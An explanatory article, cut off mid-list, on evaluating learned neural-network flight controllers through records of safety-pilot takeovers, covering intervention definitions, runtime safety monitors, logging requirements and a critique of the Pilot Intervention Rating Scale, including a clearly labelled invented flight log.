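# Using human override and intervention records to evaluate learned flight control systems

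## Learned flight control, human intervention and what is recorded

A flight controller is software that makes an aircraft follow commands from its pilot or mission computer. Many times a second, it compares sensor readings such as attitude, airspeed and altitude with the commanded values, and moves the control surfaces and throttle to reduce the difference. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for this by hand. With a *learned controller*, they train the software on data or in simulation to produce the rules, then freeze them before flight.

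When learned flight control software flies a crewed test aircraft, a person is usually ready to take back control. The flight recorder and the crew's notes document each takeover. From these records, an evaluator may learn where the controller is weak, how bad the consequences would have been, and what to change. Few such records are public for learned controllers, and much of the thinking about them comes from conventional automation or hypothetical test flights.

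### Why reading the code is not enough

Take the job of holding a pitch angle, the angle of the nose above the horizon. A hand-written control law for it might be as short as this:

elevator command = K₁ × (commanded pitch − actual pitch) − K₂ × pitch rate

The first term pushes the nose toward the target, and the second damps the motion to prevent overshoot. An engineer chooses K₁ and K₂ and can give a reason for each. Real control laws are much longer and have hidden faults of their own, but every line has a purpose that a reviewer can check.

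A neural network does the same job with layers of multiplication and addition whose coefficients, called weights, are set by training rather than by hand. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual training method, reinforcement learning. The network goes through thousands to millions of simulated interactions, receiving a reward for good behaviour and a penalty for bad, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives an example from a simulation of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 used for testing new flight software. The trained network output throttle position, roll rate and load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity), and its task was to settle into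 level flight at a given altitude, heading and speed.

A learned controller consists of numerical parameters. A small network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs has 5,059 of them (704 + 4,160 + 195), and a reviewer cannot check any single one against a requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes this point. Aircraft developers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and show at every level that the lower set covers the higher. Training interrupts this process because the trained algorithm itself becomes the lowest level of requirement. Failure analysis is also harder because engineers may be unable to predict how the network will fail.

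As a remedy, the agency suggests extensive stress testing of the component, the system and the whole aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues mention hundreds of billions of hours of testing for autonomous control in general, though the study they cite for that figure concerns self-driving cars. Evidence about a learned controller's weaknesses has to come largely from observing its behavior, and a trained pilot's decision to take over is one of the more informative observations.

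### "Learned" does not mean programmed

The FAA's roadmap, first officially released in August 2024, separates *learned AI*, which is trained beforehand and stays static in operation, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing in use (FAA, 2024). Developers can put a finished version of learned AI through safety assurance, and must do so again for each update. A controller that learns in operation has no finished version to examine, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which the agency treats as a research topic.

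The FAA also describes the learned kind as "fixed and deterministic", and those words have caused confusion. Robert Joslin, a former FAA test pilot and adviser who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, repeats them in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk to flight testers, he went further and wrongly explained the learned part as rules that a person writes, saying "The guy or gal writes the algorithm". "Deterministic" means that the same input always yields the same output. It does not mean that anyone wrote the rule connecting the two, or could predict the output without running the network.

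A trained network produces a command for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and the command may give the pilot no indication that the network can't handle the situation. An evaluator who mistakes the network for hand-written software may wrongly expect it to cover the situations its programmers thought of and to have no rule for the rest.

NASA's F-15 research flights included both kinds of network. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, recount that the first flights, in 1999, carried networks trained in advance to estimate how the aircraft would respond to its controls. By 2003 the software was revising those estimates in flight, though the flight controls did not yet fully use them. In flights from 2006 to 2008, a network that kept learning contributed directly to the control commands,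 so a pilot who intervened would have been intervening against software slightly different from that of a minute before. The network improved pitch performance under structural damage. With control-surface faults, results ranged from a slight gain in pitch rate to occasional roll oscillations in which the pilot's inputs and the aircraft's motion reinforced each other.

### Who can take over, and how

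Hobbs and colleagues worked out the handovers in detail for a hypothetical test they called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation on a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman carries a *safety pilot*, who watches the controller and takes over when necessary, and a test engineer, who switches the network on and off for each test point (a planned manoeuvre under set conditions). A control selector passes either the network's commands or the pilot's to the aircraft.

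To take over, the safety pilot sends a switch command to an envelope protection monitor, a computer that also tracks quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip, load factor and airspeed. The monitor then instructs the selector to accept the pilot's commands. It sends the same instruction automatically if the aircraft reaches one of the monitor's limits, which is called a *safety trip*. The limits are well inside what the airframe can withstand, so the pilot has room to recover. Because both routes end in the same instruction, a log of only the selector's position cannot distinguish a pilot's decision from a safety trip. There is also a separate fault path. If the collision avoidance software fails, an error signal transfers control to the pilot, even though neither a person nor a flight limit triggered the transfer.

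Crew roles vary even on one aircraft type. Hobbs and colleagues put the X-62A's safety pilot in the front seat. In the AI flights covered by Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*, the front-seat pilot ran the test points and the safety pilot sat in the back. A log entry of only "front seat took control" could therefore refer to either role.

A *remote operator* supervises from the ground and can take control or command a change. Telemetry reaches the operator slightly late and commands take time to reach the aircraft, so the operator's decision and the aircraft's response are separate entries in the log. In Have Leash, the test conductor on the ground has less control. The conductor sees telemetry but can stop the test only by voice, and someone on board has to move the switch.

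Automatic monitors do not all disengage the controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that switch briefly to a planned safe manoeuvre, monitors that latch (they keep hold until the aircraft meets set criteria), and monitors that merely filter the commands. The filter for Have Leash solves a small optimisation problem at every time step:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

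Here u_des is the network's command, x is the aircraft's state, and each BCᵢ is a condition that keeps the aircraft from crossing a boundary, such as the edge of the test range or the minimum distance to the lead aircraft. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The network stays engaged throughout.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a related design on the X-62A, covering fourteen scenarios over five flights. The monitor blends the incoming command with a backup manoeuvre in a proportion λ, which ranges from 0, where the command passes unchanged, to 1, where the backup replaces it. It kept the aircraft within every limit in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break one. The flights show that blending works on a full-scale jet, but the pilot was human,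 so they include no interventions on a learned controller.

### What counts as an intervention

Evaluators have to define an intervention before they count anything. Under Joslin's definition, published in Defense Acquisition Magazine, an intervention is an action by the pilot to mitigate a threat or an undesired aircraft state and so maintain safety margins. The pilot interrupts or overrides a task that automation is executing or ignoring. This can happen in normal, abnormal or emergency conditions, in an uncertain environment, or in an unforeseeable situation.

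Whether a human action counts as an intervention depends mostly on its purpose. A pilot who disconnects the controller to demonstrate the switch has not intervened, however abrupt the disconnection. Joslin defines a threat as an event, condition or error that someone must manage to maintain safety margins, and an undesired aircraft state as one that has already reduced those margins. "Automation" means any device or system that independently performs a task a human used to do. This includes both ordinary autopilots and neural networks, so reports about autopilots can help to develop methods for evaluating learned controllers, but the frequencies in those reports do not apply to learned controllers.

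For learned controllers, the phrase about ignored tasks may be the most important part. In Have Leash the collision filter guards the distance to the lead aircraft. If another aircraft strays close, the safety pilot takes control until it has gone. The network may be flying its formation perfectly at that moment, but the pilot is doing a task that the automation was not doing at all. The pilot has a similar role with what Hobbs and colleagues call soft safety constraints, such as keeping out of the lead aircraft's jet wash. Training encourages the network to respect these constraints, but the filter does not enforce them, so the safety pilot decides when a violation has gone on too long.

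The list of conditions excludes very little. In a normal condition, nobody is in danger and the flight can continue by normal procedures. In an abnormal condition, nobody is in danger but normal procedures are no longer enough. In an emergency, there is danger and the flight cannot continue. A five-second near-collision after which the flight continues fits none of these definitions neatly. An *uncertain environment* is one about which too little is known to judge what may happen or how likely it is. An *unforeseeable* situation is one that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. This is a stricter test than *unforeseen*, which means only that the designers did not anticipate the situation.

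An *intervention* is a human action, taken to maintain safety margins, that interrupts or replaces a task the automation is performing, or performs one it has left undone. This wording is slightly wider than interruption alone because a person cannot interrupt a task that nobody is performing. A *disengagement* is any event in which the controller loses command of the aircraft, whether a person or an automatic monitor caused it. Many events, but not all, are both.

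| Event | Does the controller lose command? | Is it an intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pilot takes over because a stray aircraft is closing | Yes | Yes |
| Remote operator commands a higher altitude to clear a mast; the controller flies the climb | No | Yes |
| Engineer switches the controller off after a completed test point | Yes | No |
| Envelope monitor trips at an angle-of-attack limit | Yes | No, a safety trip |
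| Filter adjusts one command | No | No |
| Pilot corrects a setting that he entered wrongly | Sometimes | No |
| Test conductor calls a stop because the aircraft is closing too fast; the pilot switches off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot rests a hand on the disengage switch | No | No |
| Pilot knocks the switch by accident | Yes | No |

A planned handover is clearly routine only if the test point was finished. A pilot who ends the test point ten seconds early because the closing speed looks wrong has intervened, but a log entry reading "test point complete" will not show this.

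This section follows Joslin in excluding pilots' corrections of their own mistakes. His study of safety reports also excluded corrections of another pilot's error, refusals of an air traffic control instruction, and air traffic control's corrections of pilots. The aim is to isolate what the automation did. If a crew enters the wrong formation position and the network flies accurately to it, the network has worked correctly. Evaluators should still keep such events under a separate label, because a slip that recurs across crews suggests a poor interface, and a network that reacts violently to an unusual but permitted setting has a fault of its own.

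A safety trip involves no human decision, but the pilot then has to fly the recovery. The recovery belongs with the trip, because counting it as a separate intervention would record one event twice. Classification is harder when the pilot and the monitor act within the same fraction of a second, because only precise timing of the switch command and of the limit being reached can show which acted first.

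The test conductor's voice command in the table is an intervention that began on the ground, because the conductor was correcting the automation by instructing the pilot. It may resemble the exchanges with air traffic control that Joslin excluded, but a controller who tells a pilot to descend is correcting the pilot. If the conductor had stopped the test because the range booking had run out, the event would have been only a disengagement.

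A pilot's hand on the switch does not change how the aircraft flies, so it cannot count as an intervention. It is still worth recording in the notes, because it may be the only outward sign that the pilot was about to act. Blending monitors are hard to label yes or no, because the controller loses command at λ = 1, even if only for a second, and shares command below that. Logging λ over time is better than forcing a yes-or-no label.

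### What a record must hold

The aircraft's state before the intervention shows what threat the pilot faced, and its state afterwards shows whether the action restored the margins or made the situation worse. A few seconds of data on either side may not be enough if the controller had been drifting for a minute beforehand.

Records of the controller's inputs and outputs help engineers tell a bad decision from bad information. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of GPS and dropped data among the conditions that could lead to an accident, and a network that receives a stale position for the lead aircraft may respond appropriately to that wrong position. Engineers also need the inputs for *replay*, in which they re-run the flight in simulation without the intervention to estimate what the controller would have done. In Have Leash, the recorder's three listed feeds are data from the airframe, the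 network's inputs and outputs, and the filter's inputs, outputs and status. They do not include the pilot's switch command, which is the most important signal for a study of interventions. Hobbs and colleagues do, however, require the log to capture all data from the flight, and they count failure to keep data as a separate hazard.

The record should include the software version because retraining can change behaviour anywhere, including in situations that the old version handled well. A takeover is therefore evidence about the version in use at the time. If the controller learns in operation, the record also needs a copy of its weights at that moment. The settings of the automatic monitors should be recorded too. Hobbs and colleagues ask how much buffer the filter needs so that the envelope monitor trips less often, and changing that buffer will alter how many problems reach the pilot, even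 if the network stays the same.

How serious an event is depends on the phase of flight and the weather. A small deviation may be a nuisance at cruising altitude but an emergency at fifty feet, and the severity rating on Joslin's proposed six-point Pilot Intervention Rating Scale accounts for this difference. The weather also indicates whether the controller was operating in conditions its developer had prepared it for. Have Leash allows only daytime flights in good visibility, so even a perfect record from it would not show how the controller performs at night or in cloud.

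Timestamps have to come from synchronised clocks and cover more than one moment. The useful moments are when the threat became visible in the data, when the person acted, and when control transferred. The intervals between them indicate how much margin remained.

The pilot's stated reason is often the only source for what the pilot saw through the window but no sensor measured. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, Joslin's rating card has room for a brief note naming the AI system and the intervention. He told his audience that an engineer or another crew member who is not flying should fill in the card when the manoeuvre happens and bring it to the debriefing. That timing is sensible because a pilot who writes later has heard everyone else's explanation. A stated reason is still one person's account, and Joslin noted that nobody verifies the accuracy of the voluntary safety reports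 in his study and that the writer's employer and past experience can colour them. Pilots also differ in when they act, which is a good reason to record who was flying. Hobbs and colleagues class the safety pilot as one of three monitors on the aircraft, and the only one whose response is not deterministic.

Finally, the record has to include the flights on which nobody intervened, because three takeovers in five attempts mean something different from three in five hundred. Evaluators call the denominator *exposure*, meaning the flights, hours or manoeuvres over which they count, together with the conditions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* gives an exposure figure for one recent X-62A experiment, 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. A test team that saves detailed data only when someone presses the switch loses the denominator and cannot find the occasions on which the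 pilot should have acted but did not.

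## The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale and its trial on safety reports

Joslin's proposed Pilot Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS) gives each intervention a score from 1 to 6, based on the consequence the pilot avoided and whether an existing procedure was enough to avoid it. Test teams need a way to rank interventions because a plain count gives the same weight to a safety pilot taking over when the aircraft is taxiing too slowly as to one taking over when it is about to miss the runway.

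Joslin told flight testers that the usual schemes for classifying safety events concentrate on crews' errors and leave good performance to free-text comments. His Embry-Riddle faculty page, *Robert E Joslin*, includes a 2020 essay titled "Pilot error! What about pilot saves?" According to an Embry-Riddle news article, his colleague Kristy Kiernan also saw that researchers have plenty of data on technical failures and human errors but little on what crews do right. A high PIRS score is therefore a credit to the pilot. If a learned controller was flying, the score also indicates a serious gap in the controller, and a test team would use it mainly to identify such gaps.

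### What PIRS takes from older rating scales

In Defense Acquisition (2025), Joslin writes that researchers and manufacturers once used their own scales for *handling qualities*, how easily and precisely a pilot can fly an aircraft's intended tasks, so manufacturers had no consistent way to show that they met the rules. George Cooper of Ames Research Center devised a common scale, which was later revised into the Cooper-Harper scale. It runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (the pilot will lose control during part of the task).

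The pilot starts at the lower left of a chart and answers up to three yes/no questions. If the aircraft is not controllable, the rating is 10. If it is controllable but the pilot cannot get adequate performance with a tolerable workload, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If performance is adequate but the aircraft needs improvement, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it needs no improvement, the rating is 1, 2 or 3. Within each band, the pilot chooses the number mostly by how hard it was to compensate for the aircraft's faults.

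Test pilots at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, used this layout for the Bedford scale, which rates workload instead. Its ten ratings describe how much capacity the pilot had left for other tasks, and a 10 means the pilot abandoned the task. In Defense Acquisition Magazine, Joslin also describes a six-level scale for pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response keep each other going.

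PIRS has the same lower-left starting point and yes/no branches, and like the oscillation scale, it has six scores. Raters must give whole numbers, and Joslin teased pilots who hedge with a 4.5. Flight testers already carry cards of this kind, so they would have little to learn to use a PIRS card.

Despite the resemblance, the two scales require raters to know very different things. A Cooper-Harper pilot has just flown the task and felt how much effort it took, while a PIRS rater has to estimate what would have happened if the pilot had not stepped in. The Cooper-Harper chart also ends in a decision about the aircraft, from satisfactory to "improvement mandatory", while PIRS does not separate acceptable from unacceptable. A flight tester in Joslin's audience raised this and said that PIRS looked more like a safety scale. Joslin replied that it covers both, but he did not say which ratings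 would be unacceptable.

Joslin argues that the older scales rate the pilot and the machine together, so the pilot's skill, alertness and judgment influence the result. He wants PIRS to address this problem for aircraft with AI systems, but the pilot still influences the score. Suppose two pilots face the same controller failure. One remembers and follows the checklist, while the other forgets it and improvises. The first event gets an odd score and the second gets the even score above it, although the controller did the same thing both times.

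Joslin also cites the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers, as a theoretical basis for the scale. The connection is loose, because a controller could fly in a way that no pilot would mistake for human and still never need an intervention. Joslin wants controllers to be at least as safe as human pilots. To test that, evaluators would also need to score human pilots on the same tasks, with a second pilot free to take over.

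### From yes or no to a score

A rater using the chart in Defense Acquisition Magazine first decides whether the pilot intervened. If the pilot did, the event is Level 1 if the flight could continue under normal procedures. Otherwise it is Level 2, or Level 3 if the aircraft or any person was in danger.

The last choice is whether the pilot responded with an existing procedure or an *ad hoc* one. Joslin, in Defense Acquisition (2025), defines an existing procedure as one from a pocket checklist, the flight manual or the equivalent. An *ad hoc* procedure is an adaptation of an existing one or an entirely new one.

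| Score | Level and condition avoided | Consequence avoided | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3, emergency | Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death | Ad hoc |
| 5 | 3, emergency | Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death | Existing |
| 4 | 2, abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | Ad hoc |
| 3 | 2, abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | Existing |
| 2 | 1, normal | Inconvenience only | Ad hoc |
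| 1 | 1, normal | Inconvenience only | Existing |

If L is the level and a is 1 for an ad hoc procedure and 0 for an existing one, then:

score = 2L − 1 + a

The scale always gives more weight to the avoided consequence than to the procedure, so a textbook response to an emergency scores 5, higher than the most inventive response to an abnormal condition.

The chart gives sensible results only if the rater answers the middle questions as if the pilot had not intervened. In the hypothetical Have Leash test, the safety pilot takes control until a stray aircraft has gone. The flight can then continue under normal procedures, so a literal answer puts a near-collision at Level 1. The abstract of the scale's trial, *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale to Aviation Safety Reporting System*, gives a better rule, that the score reflects the consequence of the threat had the pilot not intervened.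 Under this rule, the rater imagines the collision and arrives at Level 3. The printed questions do not make this clear, so a test team should include the rule in its instructions.

The question about procedures is easier to answer because it concerns what the pilot actually did. But "ad hoc" covers a very wide range. Joslin told his audience that switching the steps of a checklist would count. So would the improvisation of the airliner crew at Sioux City, who lost all hydraulics and steered back to the airport with uneven engine thrust. In an emergency, both responses would score 6. Joslin cites Sioux City as a model of pilot judgment, but over half the people on board survived and many did not. The chart has no level for such a partial success, because every level is defined by a consequence that the pilot avoided.

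At the bottom of the chart, the text of the magazine's digital edition has a 2 beside the "No Pilot Action" branch. Joslin does not explain it, and a 2 already means an improvised response in a normal condition, so it is probably a misprint. The safest practice is to give flights without intervention no score and count them as exposure. The branch's description is a bigger problem. It equates no pilot action with no inconvenience and no safety consequence, so a flight on which the pilot should have acted but did not would be grouped with uneventful flights.

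### Three definitions of the levels

Level 2 is contradictory because an abnormal condition, by definition, puts nobody in danger, yet the chart lists minor injury among the consequences that the pilot avoided at that level. Suppose a controller begins an abrupt pitch change, and the pilot stops it before it throws a flight attendant against the galley and sprains her wrist. The consequence column puts this at Level 2, but the definitions rule that out because a person was in danger. A rater who works through the questions in order may stop at Level 1, because an airliner can usually carry on normally after someone sprains a wrist.

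In his talk, Joslin used yet another basis, grading events by urgency with definitions he attributed to the airworthiness rules. Under these definitions, an emergency requires the pilot's immediate awareness and intervention, while an abnormal condition requires immediate awareness but allows later intervention. Urgency and severity often go together, but a slow fuel leak over an ocean may leave the crew an hour to decide and still end in a ditching. A brief overspeed may require action within seconds and lead to nothing worse than an inspection.

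A test team that adopts PIRS would have to choose one of these bases and write it on the card. Severity seems the best choice for evaluating a controller, because it is closest to what the score is meant to measure. The team can record urgency separately, as the time between the first sign of the threat and the pilot's action.

### The trial on safety reports

Joslin had no access to flight-test reports on interventions, many of which are proprietary or identify the people involved, so he used the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary accounts of safety problems for NASA and the FAA. He had looked at a database of flight-test accidents going back to the B-17 prototype but decided that much of it was too dated. Accidents would also be a poor sample, since a scale of avoided consequences needs cases in which the pilot succeeded.

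Joslin searched the narratives for "automation", "intervention" and their derivatives, and got 139 hits. According to the trial's abstract, 35 reports were relevant to a pilot's intervention in an automated task. If both figures come from the same search, about three-quarters of the hits were irrelevant. Joslin's joking example of a false hit was a pilot who had to intervene with a passenger over an automated coffee maker. Someone had to read every narrative to remove such cases, and Joslin doubted that a large language model would judge the context well. He also excluded other cases, such as pilots correcting their own mistakes.

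The keywords must also have missed many interventions. For example, a pilot who writes "I clicked off the autopilot and flew the approach by hand" has described an intervention without using either word. The 35 reports are therefore a collection of examples and cannot be used to estimate how often pilots override automation.

Each report got one score. Joslin went through three of them in his talk:

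- **Score 5.** The flight director, which displays steering guidance to the pilot, showed the aircraft exactly on course. The pilot had to intervene to avoid missing the runway entirely. The correction may have been a simple one, but it came close to the ground.
- **Score 1.** The aircraft reached 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250. Joslin treated the avoided consequence as a violation of the rules, with no danger to the aircraft.
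- **Score 3.** The aircraft would have exceeded a speed limit without the pilot's intervention, but it was well away from the ground.

The two speed events show that scores depend on context. Joslin said in his spoken explanation that a non-critical phase of flight made the second event a 3 "instead of the one". That can't be right, because a less critical phase should only lower a score, so he may have meant instead of a 5. The scores more likely differ because one pilot avoided breaking a traffic rule and the other avoided exceeding a limit of the aircraft. When asked about overspeeds, Joslin added that an aircraft going too fast might be overtaking another, and a collision could be developing. A rater would therefore need to know about the other traffic to decide whether the same 20 knots deserved a 1 or a 5.

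The paper and the talk describe the overall result differently. *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* reports that most interventions had high scores, meaning that an emergency would have followed if the pilot had not acted. In the May 2026 talk, Joslin described "kind of an even split" between emergency and normal interventions. Both could be true if emergencies were only a slight majority, or the raters may have changed some scores or the set of reports between the two presentations. Without a published count for each score, nobody can tell which explanation is right, and neither description should serve as an estimate of how severe interventions usually are.

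Joslin reported scores from 1 to 5. No report received the top score of 6, which is for an improvised response to an emergency, the kind of pilot judgment he most wants to capture. One possible reason is that the search missed such reports, because a pilot who improvises after a rare failure may write about the failure and never mention automation.

### How much the trial supports the scale

All of these reports, which date from the 1980s to 2024, concern conventional automation. Joslin avoided the term "AI" in his findings because none of the pilots had written about it. His main finding was that automated systems had gaps in handling deviations in track, airspeed and altitude. According to the abstract, developers must close these gaps before a fully autonomous aircraft is certified. The finding is plausible for autopilots and flight directors of the period, but a neural network may have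 quite different weaknesses that these reports cannot reveal.

Each report is also thin evidence, since it is voluntary and unverified, and rating it does not make it more accurate. *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, a meeting account from the US health research agency AHRQ, reports that Linda Connell, as director of ASRS, described its data as qualitative. The pilot who intervened often writes the report, and the rater has only that account from which to judge what would have happened without the intervention. In flight testing, the rater could at least check the pilot's account against recorded data.

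Voluntary reporting has a further weakness for test teams evaluating a learned controller, who mostly want to find hazards they do not yet understand. The textbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* warns that many submissions only remind a system's operators of hazards they already understand but find hard to avoid.

The abstract fairly describes the study as preliminary and as a contribution to validating the scale. The trial showed that someone can read a narrative about automation and settle on a PIRS score. It did not show that the scores are correct, because there was no independent measure of the consequences the pilots avoided. It also did not test the scale in flight, since the rater worked from written reports and had time to reread them.

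Embry-Riddle's list of Joslin's work includes a 2025 conference session on the scale for safety reporting systems, the magazine article and the 2026 talk, but no use of PIRS on a learned controller. Nobody else appears to have published such a use, or to have tested whether different raters give the same event the same score. For learned flight control, PIRS is still a proposal, and the contents page of Defense Acquisition Magazine describes it as a scale that "can be created" for test flights with AI.

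### An invented flight log

The following log is invented, because no public log for a learned controller includes PIRS scores. One version of a learned controller makes 200 flights with a safety pilot on board. The pilot intervenes once on each of 12 flights.

| Event (invented log) | Interventions | Score | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow taxiing | 3 | 1 | Avoided a delay; normal procedure |
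| Rising speed in descent | 2 | 3 | Avoided exceeding an aircraft limit; existing procedure |
| Crosswind drift on landing | 5 | 5 | Close to the ground; existing procedure |
| Vehicle on the runway | 1 | 5 | Avoided a collision; existing procedure |
| Lost airspeed data in the climb | 1 | 6 | Avoided a possible loss of control; improvised |

The log has seven interventions at Level 3, two at Level 2 and three at Level 1. Engineers can use the scores to decide where to look first, but different kinds of events can have the same score. Six events scored 5. In five of them the controller drifted in a crosswind, which is a recurring weakness in an ordinary task. The sixth involved a vehicle on the runway, and its cause may lie outside the controller. Engineers have to read the descriptions to see the difference.

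### Why nobody should average the scores

The average severity score can get worse even when the controller improves. In the invented log, the scores for the 12 interventions add up to 45, an average of 3.75. If the developer fixes the slow taxiing and nothing else changes, the three 1s disappear and the average rises to 42 ÷ 9, or about 4.67.

That problem would arise with any measure that leaves out the uneventful flights. PIRS scores have another problem because they are *ordinal*, meaning they rank events but do not measure the distance between them. Joslin makes this point about the pilot-induced oscillation scale, where a rating of 6 does not mean twice the susceptibility of a 3. It applies equally to his own scale.

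The scores only rank interventions by increasing severity, so a comparison of average scores depends on the spacing between the numbers, which nobody has measured. Suppose controller A has two interventions that both score 3, while controller B has one that scores 1 and one that scores 5. Both average 3. Any other increasing numbers would serve equally well as labels. If 1, 3 and 5 are replaced with 1, 10 and 1,000, A averages 10 and B averages 500.5, so B looks far worse. If they are replaced with 1, 4 and 5, A averages 4 and B averages 3, so A looks worse, even though the interventions and their order of severity are the same.

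PIRS also combines the severity of the avoided consequence and the pilot's response into one number. Only the procedure changes between ratings 3 and 4, whereas between 4 and 5 the avoided consequence gets worse while the pilot's response becomes more routine. A one-point difference therefore does not mean the same thing across the scale.

Counts avoid these problems. For the invented log, the counts for scores 1 to 6 are 3, 0, 2, 0, 6 and 1. The median, which is 5 here, is also valid because it uses only the order of the scores. But it leaves out a lot of information. It would still be 5 without the lost-airspeed event, which may be the most instructive event in the log.

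Joslin says that numerical scores make it easy to compare pilots and aircraft, and the abstract recommends PIRS for consolidating findings from different reporting systems. Teams can do this by setting their counts side by side, provided they applied the same definitions. If an organisation wants a single figure, it should assign explicit weights to the levels and justify them, for example by estimating the cost of the consequences. Others can then dispute the weights, whereas anyone who averages the raw scores is assuming, without stating it, that the steps between levels are equal.

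### The rule for take-off and landing

In his talk, Joslin gave a scoring rule that is not printed on the chart. Any intervention during a critical phase of flight (take-off and departure, or approach and landing) is rated at the top level, even if the correction was simple. So is any intervention to avoid a collision or an unusual attitude, whatever the phase.

Margins are small near the ground, and with a fixed rule, the rater doesn't have to guess how far a drift would have gone. But under this rule, a controller whose only task is landing can never score below 5. That leaves only two possible scores, and which one it receives depends on what the pilot did.

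The rule can greatly change the number of Level 3 events, as the invented log shows. All five of its crosswind drifts score 5, though some might have taken the aircraft off the runway and others might have ended with a touchdown slightly off the centreline. If data showed that all five were of the milder kind, with no danger and no need for anything beyond normal procedures, each would score 1 on the chart. The number of Level 3 events would then fall from seven to two for the same flights.

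The ratings also depend heavily on where a critical phase begins and ends. Joslin says the literature generally agrees on his list of critical phases. The US rule that limits distractions for airline crews is broader, covering taxiing and all flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. Under that definition, the three slow-taxiing events in the invented log would also move to Level 3, which would then hold ten of the twelve events. Joslin's example of 270 knots at 7,000 feet would probably rise from a 1 to a 5.

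A test team could keep the rule as a warning flag and add a measurement that distinguishes landing events by severity. For crosswind drift, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its height when the pilot took over would be enough. An engineer could then tell whether the aircraft was drifting slightly or about to leave the runway, and could compare software versions.

### Whether raters would agree

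Joslin prefers a number to a narrative partly because "a five is a five is a five". It is an open question whether two raters would give the same event the same number, and agreement could differ between the two parts of the scale. Raters can check the manual to see whether a procedure existed, but they will probably disagree more about what would have happened without the pilot.

Testing this would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give the same set of narratives and flight data to a number of trained raters, have them score the events independently, and repeat the exercise weeks later to see whether the raters also agree with themselves. The simplest result is the share of events on which two raters agree, but some agreement will happen by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

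κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters assign levels to the twelve events in the invented log. Each puts three events at Level 1, two at Level 2 and seven at Level 3, but they choose the same level for only nine events. Observed agreement is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Chance agreement is (3/12)² + (2/12)² + (7/12)², or about 0.43, which gives a kappa of about 0.56.

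Even that figure could overstate the scale's reliability. Joslin's rule fixes the level of the five landing drifts and the vehicle on the runway, so the raters agree on those six without having to judge how bad the outcome would have been. Their three disagreements would then all be among the other six events, so they would agree on only half of the cases that needed judgment. A proper study should report the two groups separately. It should also use weighted kappa for the full scores, because confusing a 1 with a 6 is a much worse error than confusing a 5 with a 6.

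The best defence of PIRS against most of these objections is that it has to work in a cockpit. Joslin stresses in Defense Acquisition that the process is short, simple and practical in actual flight conditions. A more exact scale might require probabilities or margins that nobody on board could supply while also watching the aircraft. A quick score can still show which events need attention first, and the card has room for a note. Joslin also requires a later check of whether each intervention was appropriate.

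This defence is sound for a first score. It is weaker when the score is used to compare controllers, because by then the team has the recorded data and plenty of time. It would be sensible for the crew to score the event in flight, for someone who has not seen that score to rate it again from the data, and for the team to keep both scores. Where they differ, the event probably needs a closer look, and over many flights the differences would provide some of the missing evidence on how well raters agree.

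## Telling known situations from unforeseen ones

A safety pilot may take over because the controller mishandled an ordinary landing, or because the aircraft met something nobody had prepared it for. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, Joslin would respond to known environments and foreseeable situations with better algorithms and procedures, and to uncertain environments and unforeseen situations with more test flights. An evaluator who misclassifies a takeover may therefore lead engineers to choose the wrong remedy.

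### Uncertain, unforeseen and unforeseeable

Joslin's definition of an intervention, given in Defense Acquisition Magazine, refers to both uncertain environments and unforeseeable situations, which are easy to confuse. Uncertainty depends on the information available at the time, while foreseeability depends on what the designers could have anticipated. A pilot approaching a country airstrip in patchy fog doesn't know whether a deer is on the runway, but any designer could have foreseen deer. The reverse happened in 1989, when an airliner lost all its hydraulic fluid on the way to Chicago. The crew knew what had failed because the gauges read zero, but they had no plan for it.

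Joslin uses "unforeseen" and "unforeseeable" interchangeably, although their meanings differ greatly. In his talk, he used "unforeseen" when defining an intervention, then defined "unforeseeable" without settling what "reasonably" means in that definition. He drew on a document from the French Air and Space Academy (AAE), probably *Dealing with Unforeseen Situations in Flight*, which describes the unforeseen as an everyday matter for aviators. *Unexpected Situations*, a later AAE study, calls such events fairly frequent despite ever more thorough planning. Events that nobody could reasonably have anticipated must be much rarer.

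"Unforeseen" is a more useful label than "unforeseeable" for a situation in a flight log, because an evaluator can check it against the developer's list of hazards and training scenarios. Calling a situation unforeseeable requires judging what a reasonable designer would have thought of, and people usually make that judgment after an accident, when the hazard looks obvious.

### Three ways a situation can be known

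Even "unforeseen" is too vague for sorting interventions, because a situation can be known in three separate ways:

- **Operating conditions.** The developer states where the controller may fly, for example in daylight with a crosswind of up to 20 knots. An evaluator compares the logged conditions with that statement.
- **Training data.** The controller practised the situation, or something close to it, often enough to influence its weights. Only the developer's training records can show this.
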